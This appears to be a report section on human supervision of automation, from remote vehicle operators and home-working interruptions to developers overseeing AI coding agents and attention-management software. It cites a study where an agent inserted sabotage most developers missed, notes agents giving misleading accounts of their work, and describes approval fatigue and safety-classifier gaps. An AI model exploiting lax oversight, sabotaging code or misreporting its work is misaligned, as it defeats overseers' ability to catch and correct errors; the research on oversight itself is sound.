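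All seven American companies described company facilities or dedicated centres, and none mentioned operators who work from home. Tesla stated that its operators work exclusively from such sites. Several of the companies' safeguards would be hard to reproduce at home, including entry badges, supervisors in the room, and phones kept out of reach. Zoox also forbids its operators to take sensitive information out of the centre.

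Much less is known about the people who supervise small delivery robots on pavements. According to *Attune* (2026), they watch camera feeds for long periods, either continuously or in response to alerts. Markey's inquiry didn't cover the main pavement-robot companies. There is also a lack of reliable documentation on how many robots each operator supports and whether any operators work from home.

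## Interruptions in the home office

Remote operators work in rooms where an employer can keep phones out of reach and visitors outside. An office worker who supervises software from her kitchen table has to do this herself. Whether homes distract people more than offices depends largely on the household. Someone with her own room and nobody else in the house is probably interrupted less than she would be in a busy office, while someone who shares a table with a child is probably interrupted more.

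### Where interruptions come from

People working at home are interrupted by their household, colleagues, devices and own impulses. Some interruptions can wait, such as a news alert, which a person can postpone by silencing their phone until lunchtime. Others, such as a toddler falling over, need attention immediately.

| Source | Can usually wait | Usually can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Household | A question about dinner | A child who comes home from school ill |
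| Colleagues | A request for a progress report | A call about a customer's emergency |
| Devices | A news alert, most e-mail | A lost internet connection |
| The worker herself | The urge to put on some washing | Hunger, eventually |

In *Working From Home During COVID-19*, Leroy, Schmidt and Madjar (2021) studied how the mix of interruptions changed when work moved home. They surveyed 249 American employees in two waves and distinguished five kinds of interruption: intrusions by another person, distractions (such as noise), breaks, multitasking, and surprises (unexpected problems). People reported far more interruptions than before the pandemic. The largest increases were in intrusions, distractions and multitasking unrelated to work.

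Women reported a greater increase in interruptions than men, and both colleagues and relatives interrupted them more. Even when both partners worked from home, women reported more demands from childcare and housework, according to UConn Today's *Women Are Facing Greater Interruption Challenges with Remote Work*. People with a workspace to themselves reported fewer household interruptions. Household interruptions and intrusions by colleagues were associated with emotional exhaustion and lower performance.

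The survey probably overstates how distracting a home normally is. The typical respondent lived with a partner and had children or other dependants, at a time when many schools were closed. Respondents presumably also had to remember how often people had interrupted them before the pandemic.

Caroline Knight and colleagues, writing in HRM Online, analysed 112 comments from 95 people, mostly Australian managers and professionals, who named interruptions as a major challenge of home working in April and May 2020. Surprises such as a failed internet connection accounted for 48 percent of the comments, household distractions for 28 percent and meetings for 20 percent. Fewer than 5 percent were about intrusions by colleagues. The interruptions people complained about most may not be the ones that happened most often.

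More recent studies describe both fewer interruptions and other distractions at home. In *Taming the chimera of hybrid work* (2025), managers who worked partly at home told interviewers that they were interrupted less there and used the time for concentrated work. Office workers in *Framework for Health-Promoting Environments for Office Workers* (2026) valued the silence at home, but children, mess and snacks distracted them. How well they could focus depended on who else was in the house. *Unfinished Tasks and Unsettled Minds* (2025), a Dutch diary study of personal smartphone use at work, leaves open whether working at home simply replaces work interruptions with personal ones.

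### Output at home and in the office

The most favourable evidence for home working comes from a randomised trial that began in December 2010 at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency. *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) reports that 503 of the roughly 1,000 call-centre staff in two Shanghai departments volunteered to work at home four days a week. The 249 who qualified had at least six months in the job, broadband and a private room to work in. A lottery assigned those with even-numbered birthdays to work at home for nine months and the others to stay in the office.

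Performance was 13 percent higher in the home group. Nine points of this came from working more minutes per shift, because people took fewer breaks and less sick leave. The other four points, less than a third of the gain, came from handling more calls a minute, which the workers attributed to quieter surroundings.

A second randomised trial found the opposite. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, set up a data-entry business in Chennai, India, and hired 235 people for eight weeks. They assigned 124 to work at home and 111 to an office, with identical laptops, tasks and pay. The home group made 18 percent fewer correct entries a minute, and 30 percent fewer on hard tasks such as copying handwriting. Its accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points lower.

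Distraction may explain only part of home workers' lower output. Their keyboards and mice were idle for about 17 percent of the time they were logged in, compared with 14.6 percent for office workers. The extra idle time would reduce output by only about 3 percent, so most of the gap arose while people were typing. Background noise could slow someone who keeps typing, but about a third of the gap came from slower learning, which may have more to do with having no experienced colleague nearby than with distraction.

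Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, followed 10,384 professionals at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company, for 17 months. After the company moved everyone to working from home in March 2020, employees worked about 1.6 to 2.1 hours more a day but completed roughly the same number of tasks, so their output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. Because the study compared work before and during the pandemic, the pandemic itself may explain some of these changes, although they did not follow infection rates or the easing of lockdowns.

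For 914 of these employees, the researchers also measured focus time, which they defined as blocks of at least two hours without meetings, calls or e-mail. It fell by 1.4 to 2.7 hours a week, from an average of about 34, because employees attended more meetings, many of them short. This measure doesn't include household interruptions, so a two-hour block still counts as focus time even if a child walks in three times.

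### Why the results conflict

Whether home is quieter than the office depends on both places. Ctrip accepted only people with a private room to work in at home, and they had left a large call centre full of people talking. Atkin and colleagues note that a typical urban Indian home is crowded and surrounded by street noise, so the office in their study was probably quieter than home.

The tasks also differed. Call-centre workers receive calls one at a time from a central queue and have nothing to resume when a call ends. IT professionals have to coordinate with others, and at HCL doing this remotely broke up the day. The loss on hard tasks in Chennai also suggests that demanding work suffers more at home, at least for people who are still learning it.

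People with caring duties often do worse when they work from home. At HCL, productivity fell more among employees with children, though it also fell among those without. Women's output fell more than men's even among childless employees, so children did not explain the whole difference. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that parents and parents-in-law expected more of women who were at home.

In Chennai, applicants who preferred to work at home were 12 percent faster than the others in tests before the job began. But working at home lowered their productivity by 27 percent, compared with 13 percent for those who preferred the office. This pattern was particularly strong among people with children or relatives to look after. Some of them seem to have preferred home because of the same duties that distracted them there.

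After a trial of home working at Ctrip, employees could choose where to work. About half of the home group returned to the office, mainly because of loneliness, and those who had performed relatively badly at home were especially likely to return. The performance gain from home working then rose from 13 to 22 percent, because employees had tried both places before choosing.

Comparing existing home workers with office workers can also mislead, because people choose where they work. *Working Remotely* found that, before the pandemic, 344 remote workers at an American company's call centres answered 11 percent fewer calls an hour than 1,621 office workers taking calls from the same queue. When the office closed and everyone worked at home, a gap of 8 percent remained between the two groups. In another version of the paper, *Working Remotely?*, Emanuel and Harrington (2023) conclude that most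 of the original gap came from who had taken the remote jobs. They also found that remote work lowered the quality of calls, particularly among inexperienced staff.

An average across all these groups is therefore of little use to an individual worker. Davis and co-authors (2023) associate fully remote work with about 10 percent lower productivity, and hybrid work with no change.

Interruptions and stress vary from day to day, even for the same person in the same home. For *Are You in the Zone When Working From Home?*, Alshaikh, Hayden-Smyth and colleagues (2026) had 87 remote workers record their workload and wellbeing four times a day for 10 days. On days when home life interrupted their work, they reported more stress and a greater need to recover, according to Workplace Insight's *Distractions at home undermine the benefits of remote work, study suggests* (2026). People who experienced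 flow, or deep absorption in a task, were less affected. It is hard to tell which came first, because absorption may help people ignore household chores, but a day without interruptions also makes it easier to become absorbed.

### Half-listening to a meeting

Sitting through a remote meeting may be the home-working habit most like supervising a machine, because a person does something else while listening for the few moments that concern her. One Microsoft employee described turning the camera off and openly doing other work until a colleague said their name, much as a Level 3 driver reads until the car requests a takeover.

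*Large Scale Analysis of Multitasking Behavior During Remote Meetings* (Cao, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2021) combines diaries from 715 Microsoft employees with records of meetings and e-mail in the United States. People sent e-mail during 31.1 percent of remote meetings in February 2020, when most still worked in the office, and 28.9 percent in May, when they worked at home. They were therefore no more likely to send e-mail during a given remote meeting at home, but they did it more often overall because the number of remote meetings more than doubled.

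The odds of sending an e-mail were 6.2 times as high in meetings of more than 80 minutes as in those of less than 20. This could happen even if people were no more distracted in the second hour than in the first, because the researchers counted anyone who sent at least one e-mail, and a long meeting gives people more time to send one. If 10 percent of people do so in 15 minutes and the rate stays constant, 47 percent will have done so after 90 minutes (1 − 0.9⁶), which raises the odds almost eightfold. Some diary entries did, however, describe attention fading.

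The odds of multitasking were 2.2 times as high in meetings of more than ten people as in meetings of two, probably because each person expects less of a large meeting to concern them. The records undercount multitasking because they exclude reading e-mail, looking at a phone and putting dinner in the oven. The researchers also analysed 100 diary entries. Participants mentioned losing attention or engagement in 36 percent of them, and in 15 percent they said that multitasking made people more productive.

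### What carries over to supervision

These studies counted calls, correct characters, completed tasks and hours, but none tested whether people notice a rare machine failure. A worker could spend the morning writing an excellent report and still miss the one payment that her AI agent sends to the wrong supplier. The closest measures, accuracy in Chennai and call quality in the American call centres, were both worse at home, but they concern mistakes in people's own work.

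A simple calculation shows why output is a poor substitute. Suppose a worker leaves her desk n times in a working day of T minutes, for d minutes each time, and that a failure does no lasting harm if she catches it within w minutes. Suppose also that she notices any failure as soon as she is at her desk. If her absences are longer than w, the share of failures she catches too late is

n(d − w)/T

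and if they are shorter, it is zero. Six absences of 10 minutes and 30 absences of 2 minutes both take an hour out of an eight-hour day. With a w of 2 minutes, the long absences make her too late for 10 percent of failures, and the short ones for none. For her own writing, the 30 short absences would probably be worse, because she would have to find her place 30 times. A home that is bad for output could therefore be tolerable for supervision, and the reverse.

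People at their desks may also fail to notice a fault, since those with other work to do tend to grow complacent about a reliable machine. Household interruptions would add to this risk.

The findings on caring duties should also apply to supervising automated systems, since a parent who has to leave the room can't watch a screen, whatever is on it. The loss on hard tasks may apply too, because a plausible but wrong invoice is harder to spot than a program that has stopped. The benefit of quiet is less certain, because call-centre staff need to hear the customer, but a person waiting for something to go wrong may become drowsy in a silent room, as drivers do on a monotonous track.

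Supervision also makes it easier to give in to an impulse. A data-entry worker who gets up to do the washing stops producing, which can reduce her pay. The supervisor of an AI agent usually loses nothing, because the agent carries on without her. After each uneventful trip, she has less reason to expect trouble during the next one. Flow may not protect her either, since a machine that works properly gives her little to become absorbed in, and if she does become absorbed, it will probably be in her own report rather than the agent's work.

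### Remedies at home and at work

A separate room is the best-supported way to reduce interruptions, though no experiment has tested it on its own. Leroy and colleagues found fewer household interruptions among people who had one, and the only trial to show a clear gain from home working required participants to have one. But people who can afford a spare room may differ in other ways, such as having older children or paid help. A room also doesn't remove the need to care for family members. In Chennai, women with good care arrangements for their families faced fewer distractions when they worked at home, so childcare may help some supervisors more than a separate room would.

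Home workers are often advised to agree on quiet hours, when relatives and colleagues leave them alone. Knight and colleagues recommend explaining to family why this time is needed and agreeing with managers how quickly people have to reply. The HCL results are a reason to take the agreement with managers seriously, because meetings and calls reduced focus time there. Quiet hours work only for interruptions that can wait, and their effect on supervision is untested.

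Knight and colleagues also suggest opening the inbox only twice a day. This seems sensible for ordinary e-mail, but treating an agent's requests for approval the same way would be dangerous, because a message waits two hours on average if the worker checks every four hours. Alerts from the machine therefore need a separate channel that stays open while everything else is silent. Putting the phone in another room may help less than people hope, since *Unfinished Tasks and Unsettled Minds* suggests that they may turn to another device instead.

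A status signal, such as a coloured light on the door or a "busy" label in a chat program, tells others whether they may interrupt. Separate signals for household and colleagues would be better than one for everybody, provided the worker remembers to change them. In *Towards Social Role-Based Interruptibility Management*, Anderson, Heinisch and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked 16 academics and technical staff over five weeks which interruptions they would accept. When people answered on a computer, they were open only to work matters 37 percent of the time and only to private matters 16 percent of the time, so a single signal would have been wrong for somebody in more than half of these cases.

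When a worker can't prevent an interruption, she can make it easier to return to her task. Sophie Leroy, who coined the term "attention residue" for unfinished work that keeps intruding on a person's thoughts, suggests writing a ready-to-resume note before leaving a task (University of Washington Bothell, *The pandemic, mother of all interruptions*, 2021). A supervisor could note what the agent was doing and what she had already checked. This helps her catch up, but nobody is watching the agent while she is away.

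Two colleagues working at home could relieve each other, each watching for half an hour with nothing else to do and then spending half an hour on other work. Short watches should limit the vigilance decrement, and having no other task should guard against complacency. The arrangement would also let a parent hand over when a child comes home ill. But it takes half of each person's working time, so it makes sense only where failures are expensive and need a fast response. They also need an explicit handover, or each may assume that the other is watching. No study has yet tested this arrangement in homes.

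### Should employers monitor home workers?

Employers have reason to want monitoring software, because they can't see whether someone at home is working. At Ctrip, performance rose when staff worked from home, although managers had worried that employees would shirk without a team leader walking the aisles. The company logged every call centrally and based about half of pay on results. Records of what people accomplished were enough oversight, at least for work that is easy to count.

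Sellers of the software argue that it can also show the benefits of working from home. Yarotsky reports 4.55 hours of focus time a day among remote workers and 3.72 among office workers in *Remote Workers Engage in Deeper Work With Fewer Interruptions, Says Hubstaff Data*. Hubstaff sells such software, so it has an interest in the result. The two groups may also hold different jobs, which could account for some of the gap. The study of HCL compared the same people before and after they began working from home, and found that their focus time fell.

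The main problem for supervisors is that the software can miss time spent reading or watching. HCL's program recorded working time when an employee had a relevant application open and was using the keyboard or mouse, and it also counted scheduled meetings. Gibbs and colleagues consider this hard to cheat, because a person would have to keep typing or moving the mouse in the right program. But it would not count ten minutes spent silently reading an agent's work, though it would count time spent ignoring the agent and typing a report. An employer who rewarded recorded time would therefore give supervisors a reason to neglect the agent.

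Photographs can show who is at a desk, but they show little about what that person has noticed. Atkin and colleagues had each laptop photograph its home user every 15 minutes, or about 140 times over a 35-hour week, to check that nobody else was doing the work. The workers gave written consent, but in a shared home a camera can also photograph relatives who have not consented.

Some monitoring happens without the worker's knowledge. HCL's employees knew about the program that tracked their working time, but not about the second tool, which supplied the data on meetings and focus time. Researchers may see more natural behaviour when monitoring is secret, but secret monitoring can't make people more careful. Open monitoring has drawbacks too. Knight and colleagues warn that close monitoring increases distress, and they advise managers against constant check-in messages, which are themselves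 interruptions.

An employer could test whether supervisors at home catch failures by occasionally inserting a harmless error and recording whether they find it. This requires no camera and doesn't penalise anyone for sitting still. The errors would have to resemble real ones and arrive irregularly, because a worker who learns to recognise the tests could pass them and still miss real errors.

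## Overseeing AI agents from a desk

Software developers were the first large group of office workers to supervise AI agents for much of the day, so most research on this work is about them. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic is also the most extreme example. In September 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Over the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the work and less time writing code line by line.

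Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution or state how much of the code went into use without human changes. The figures measure volume rather than useful work, and they also serve as advertising because Anthropic sells the tool. But nobody can read 45 times as much code as before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at the company by mid-year.

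For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three. They usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, and one person found that with five or six running, answering questions took nearly all their time.

Researchers have studied how people oversee AI agents in software companies, in open-source projects and among paid testers, but not among home workers as a group. The job needs only a laptop, so findings about prompts and reviews probably apply at home too.

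### One cycle of supervision

Suppose a developer at her kitchen table has three agents running. One removes duplicate customer records from a database, one writes tests, and one redesigns a web page. Meanwhile, she writes a proposal for her manager.

She begins by describing each task she is delegating, the files it involves and what the agent must not touch. She can easily leave out something that seems obvious to her, such as that two customers can share an address. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code and found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent).

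Then she waits, without knowing for how long. Claude Code's median stretch of work before stopping was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. She turns to her proposal, and may lose focus on that too. *Enhancing Performance or Hijacking Attention?* (Shahu, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people rarely spent more than six minutes on their main goal before doing something else.

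A person supervising several agents may not notice when one stops to ask a question. The people Long and colleagues interviewed watched for a spinning icon to stop, or clicked through their windows to check. They were most likely to miss questions and errors, the two events that needed an immediate response. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

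Next she has to remember what she asked for and find out what the agent has done since. Unlike an interrupted e-mail, the agent's work has changed while she was away. After working in another window, one interviewee could neither remember nor find the instructions given in the first. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single request, which would take about 13 minutes to read at a normal speed of 238 words a minute.

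When an AI agent requests approval for a command that would delete 4,000 records, its supervisor has to judge whether it has selected the right ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that she has two roles, because she wants the task finished and is also responsible for its safety. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

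Finally, she returns to her proposal and has to find her place again. If the command deleted the wrong records, she may not find out until a customer complains on Thursday.

These cycles quickly use up a day. If an agent works for T minutes between stops and each stop takes H minutes of her time, she can keep at most (T + H)/H agents busy. With 10 minutes between stops and 3 minutes for each one, the limit is 4.3 agents, and reaching it would leave her no time for anything else. Three agents would take 9 minutes out of every 13, leaving her 4 minutes, broken up by the stops, for the proposal. This assumes that the agents never stop at the same time. When they do, they have to queue for her, as vehicles do for a remote operator.

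### Approval prompts and takeover requests

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. Like a takeover request, it interrupts someone whose attention is elsewhere, but the risks are almost the opposite.

| | Takeover request at Level 3 | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | At least 10 seconds under UN Regulation 157 | Usually as long as the person needs |
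| If nobody responds | The car stops, perhaps in its lane | The agent waits |
| Frequency | Rare, when the automation works well | Up to hundreds a day |
| Usual correct response | Take over | Approve |
| Main danger | Responding late or driving badly | Approving too quickly |
| When a mistake becomes apparent | Within seconds | At once, or weeks later |

A driver who ignores a takeover request creates a hazard, so carmakers have good reason to make responding fast. A developer who ignores an agent's approval prompt mostly wastes time. The greater danger is approving an action without checking it, and a prompt that accepts approval with a single key makes that the easiest response.

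Sometimes an agent can't wait safely, for example when it has stopped halfway through moving a live database. More often, supervisors put pressure on themselves to hurry. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees described a late answer as "wasting my agent's time", and having three idle agents would presumably make that feeling stronger.

Most hasty approvals do no lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The company's own model, Claude, classified each action separately and with little context. A reversible mistake still does harm until somebody notices it, and an approval prompt doesn't help with mistakes that look like ordinary work. If an agent writes a plausible but wrong formula into a file it has permission to edit, the supervisor gets no warning, much like a Level 2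 driver whose car hasn't detected the lorry ahead.

### Approving without checking

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that when the company introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because approving nearly all the prompts was correct if nearly all the actions were harmless.

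In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline may also have occurred because the people who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one were those who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in a low figure. But an independent experiment that Long and colleagues cite had a similar result. Of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent, 94 percent failed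 to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted, and 56 percent accepted the malicious code even with explicit warnings.

This decline in checking is often called approval fatigue, though tiredness may be only part of it. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has also learned to expect a harmless one next, as drivers learn to expect an empty road. Users can also avoid the prompts, and according to Anthropic, 62 percent had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

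However, experienced users interrupt the agent more often. In the February study, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those who had used it for 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

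That is plausible, and would be closer to calibrated attention than approving everything by reflex. But people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. People who last for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. People made 17 percent of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is easy to see. The interruption rate also leaves out any problems people missed.

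### When output doubles

Checking finished work is a separate task from approving steps. In software, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

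The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. By comparing developers with themselves before they adopted AI, and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues cautiously attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The typical change also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

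Reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of the change. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a commented review rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, so the amount of careful review each person did seems to have been nearly fixed. Reviewers dealt with the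 extra load mainly by approving more changes without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but somebody has to notice a fault before developers can revert the change, and fewer people were looking. Developers may also repair a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the data can't show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Rapid growth also makes reverts look rarer, because reverts of last month's changes are divided by this month's larger total.

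A further check found no sign of trouble. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But He and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure captures service failures, slow-growing defects or code that nobody will understand in a year, so they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

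Code review has declined across many organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 of them. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes written without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes written with it. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about half in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the low rate partly reflects differences between these people and other programmers. Review comments per thousand lines also fell by more than half, even for changes without AI.

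### Do reviewers get used to agents?

A reviewer might approve more of an agent's work because she has become careless, or because the work has improved. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects over seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

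Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that everyone was responding to better agents. The follow-up *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that this held after accounting for the size of the change. It also looked for early signs of carelessness in the wording of comments, but the median comment had only 11 words, too few to reveal much.

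The drop in comments is weaker evidence than Yu and colleagues suggest. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as thoroughly. But better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. The study did not measure the code's quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers became less thorough. Reviews also arrived later, at a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, probably because the queue was longer and not because reviewers spent longer reading.

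### Fatigue and the number of agents

No study has measured how tired people become when overseeing one, three or six agents. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises the nearest evidence, a survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies by Julie Bedard and colleagues. The researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the figure at 18 percent in software development and 26 percent in marketing.

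In one survey, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those with less. Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools* adds that people felt more productive with each additional tool up to three, and less productive beyond that. The limit of three refers to tools, however, and one tool can run many agents. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired.

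The interviews at Microsoft suggest that the work is tiring because there is so much to keep track of. One person felt like a quarterback across three sessions and sometimes missed an alert while absorbed in one. Another kept to a single screen to keep track. Neither complained of having too little to do, which is the usual problem in an automated car.

### Better requests for attention

The experiment with paid testers suggests that sending fewer prompts, so that people pay more attention to each one, would help only a little. Even early in a session, testers refused just 17 percent of dangerous commands, so a prompt also has to make the danger easier to see. "Delete 4,000 customer records, with no backup" would probably get more attention than a line of code that does the same thing, although Anthropic did not test such a prompt.

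Risk-based approval lets routine actions through and stops only the serious ones. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and 0.8 percent are irreversible, asking only about those would produce fewer than two prompts a day. This requires a way to sort the actions. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, uses a second AI model to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

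Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw, or 89 percent. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943. For people who click as these testers did, manual approval adds almost nothing to the automatic check. However, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a stress test, an earlier version of auto mode missed 81 percent of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

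Grouping questions saves time when they concern the same task. If each question takes 2 minutes of catching up and 1 minute to answer, answering 12 questions separately takes 36 minutes. Answering them in three groups of four takes 18 minutes, because the developer catches up only once per group. The saving disappears if the four questions in a group come from four different agents, because the developer has to catch up on each one separately. The agents may also sit idle until the group is complete.

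An agent can group decisions by presenting a plan of all its steps before it starts. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of individual permission requests. They evidently think about plans more, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so an irreversible step still needs its own check beforehand.

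Summaries can help people rebuild context faster. Long and colleagues tested a program that plans which tasks can run at the same time, shows every agent's status on one screen, flags questions and summarises each agent's work. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With it, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate, ran one more agent at their busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

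The test can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the rest of the program. Its mixed result makes sense, though, because a supervisor can know that an agent has finished without knowing whether its work is right. Long and colleagues recommend linking each summary to the underlying code and records so that a supervisor can check it quickly. These links are also useful because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

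Mitchell and colleagues also want software to slow people down at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, and a second look at long runs of approvals from one reviewer. These proposals are reasonable but untested with AI agents. A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer knows less about the project.

Making actions reversible relies least on anyone's attention at the moment of approval. An agent can work on a copy of the database, move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or schedule payments for the next day. The developer who approved the wrong deletion could then restore the records on Thursday. The holding period has to be longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake. A misdirected payment could take three weeks to discover, and few suppliers would wait that long to be paid.

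## Software that decides when to interrupt

An attention management system is software that chooses when to interrupt a person or where to direct their attention. Without one, a developer who runs three AI agents gets their questions whenever the agents stop, whether she is writing or waiting for the kettle to boil. The system might hold a question until she finishes her paragraph. In a car, it might tell a driver when to look up from her e-mail.

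Few notifications today pass through software that decides when to interrupt. Talypova, Lingler and Wintersberger (2023), in *User-Centered Investigation of Features for Attention Management Systems*, cite an average of more than 50 notifications a day, most of which appear as soon as they arrive. Many people respond by silencing their phones, which also silences the rare urgent message.

### From cost-benefit alerts to breakpoints

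Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out much of the reasoning behind software that decides when to interrupt in 1999. "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" advises designers to consider the user's attention when software acts on its own initiative, and to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of waiting. Horvitz and two colleagues also described Priorities, a system that estimated how urgent each incoming e-mail was and compared the harm of leaving it unread with the harm of interrupting the user.

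The value of an e-mail is hard to estimate. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey (2010) concentrated instead on finding moments when an interruption would be less disruptive. Their system, Oasis, used statistical models of people's actions on a computer to detect breakpoints and held notifications until one arrived. Bailey and Konstan (2006), quoted by Talypova and colleagues, found that delaying a message by just a few seconds can make it much less disruptive.

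Interruptions also have benefits, which a system that only protects concentration would miss. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) gives the example of a text message from someone who will be 20 minutes late for a meeting. The recipient can use the 20 minutes if she reads the message at once, but she may already have left if the system holds it until she finishes what she is doing.

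### When is it worth waiting?

The basic rule is to interrupt when waiting would cost more than interrupting now. Waiting has two costs, the harm that the delay does and the cost of the interruption when it finally comes. If C(0) is the cost of interrupting now, C(t) the cost of interrupting after a delay t, and D(t) the expected harm from that delay, the system should interrupt now if

C(0) < D(t) + C(t)

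Suppose a driver is writing a report in a Level 3 car, and her time is worth €30 an hour. If she is interrupted mid-paragraph, she loses 60 seconds to rereading, worth €0.50. In two minutes she will reach the end of a section, where she would lose only 15 seconds, worth about €0.13.

Suppose a colleague's e-mail arrives just as the car detects dirt building up on a camera. Delaying the e-mail by two minutes would cost the colleague about €0.05. Leaving the driver unaware of the dirt for two minutes would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash costing €1 million, an expected harm of €100.

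| | Interrupt now | Wait two minutes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | €0.50 | €0.05 + €0.13 = €0.18 | Wait |
| Safety alert | €0.50 | €100 + €0.13 = €100.13 | Interrupt |

These numbers are illustrative, but neither decision depends on their exact values. Delaying the e-mail would have to cost more than seven times as much to justify an interruption. The safety alert would still be worth sending if the added risk of a crash were 1 in 2 million.

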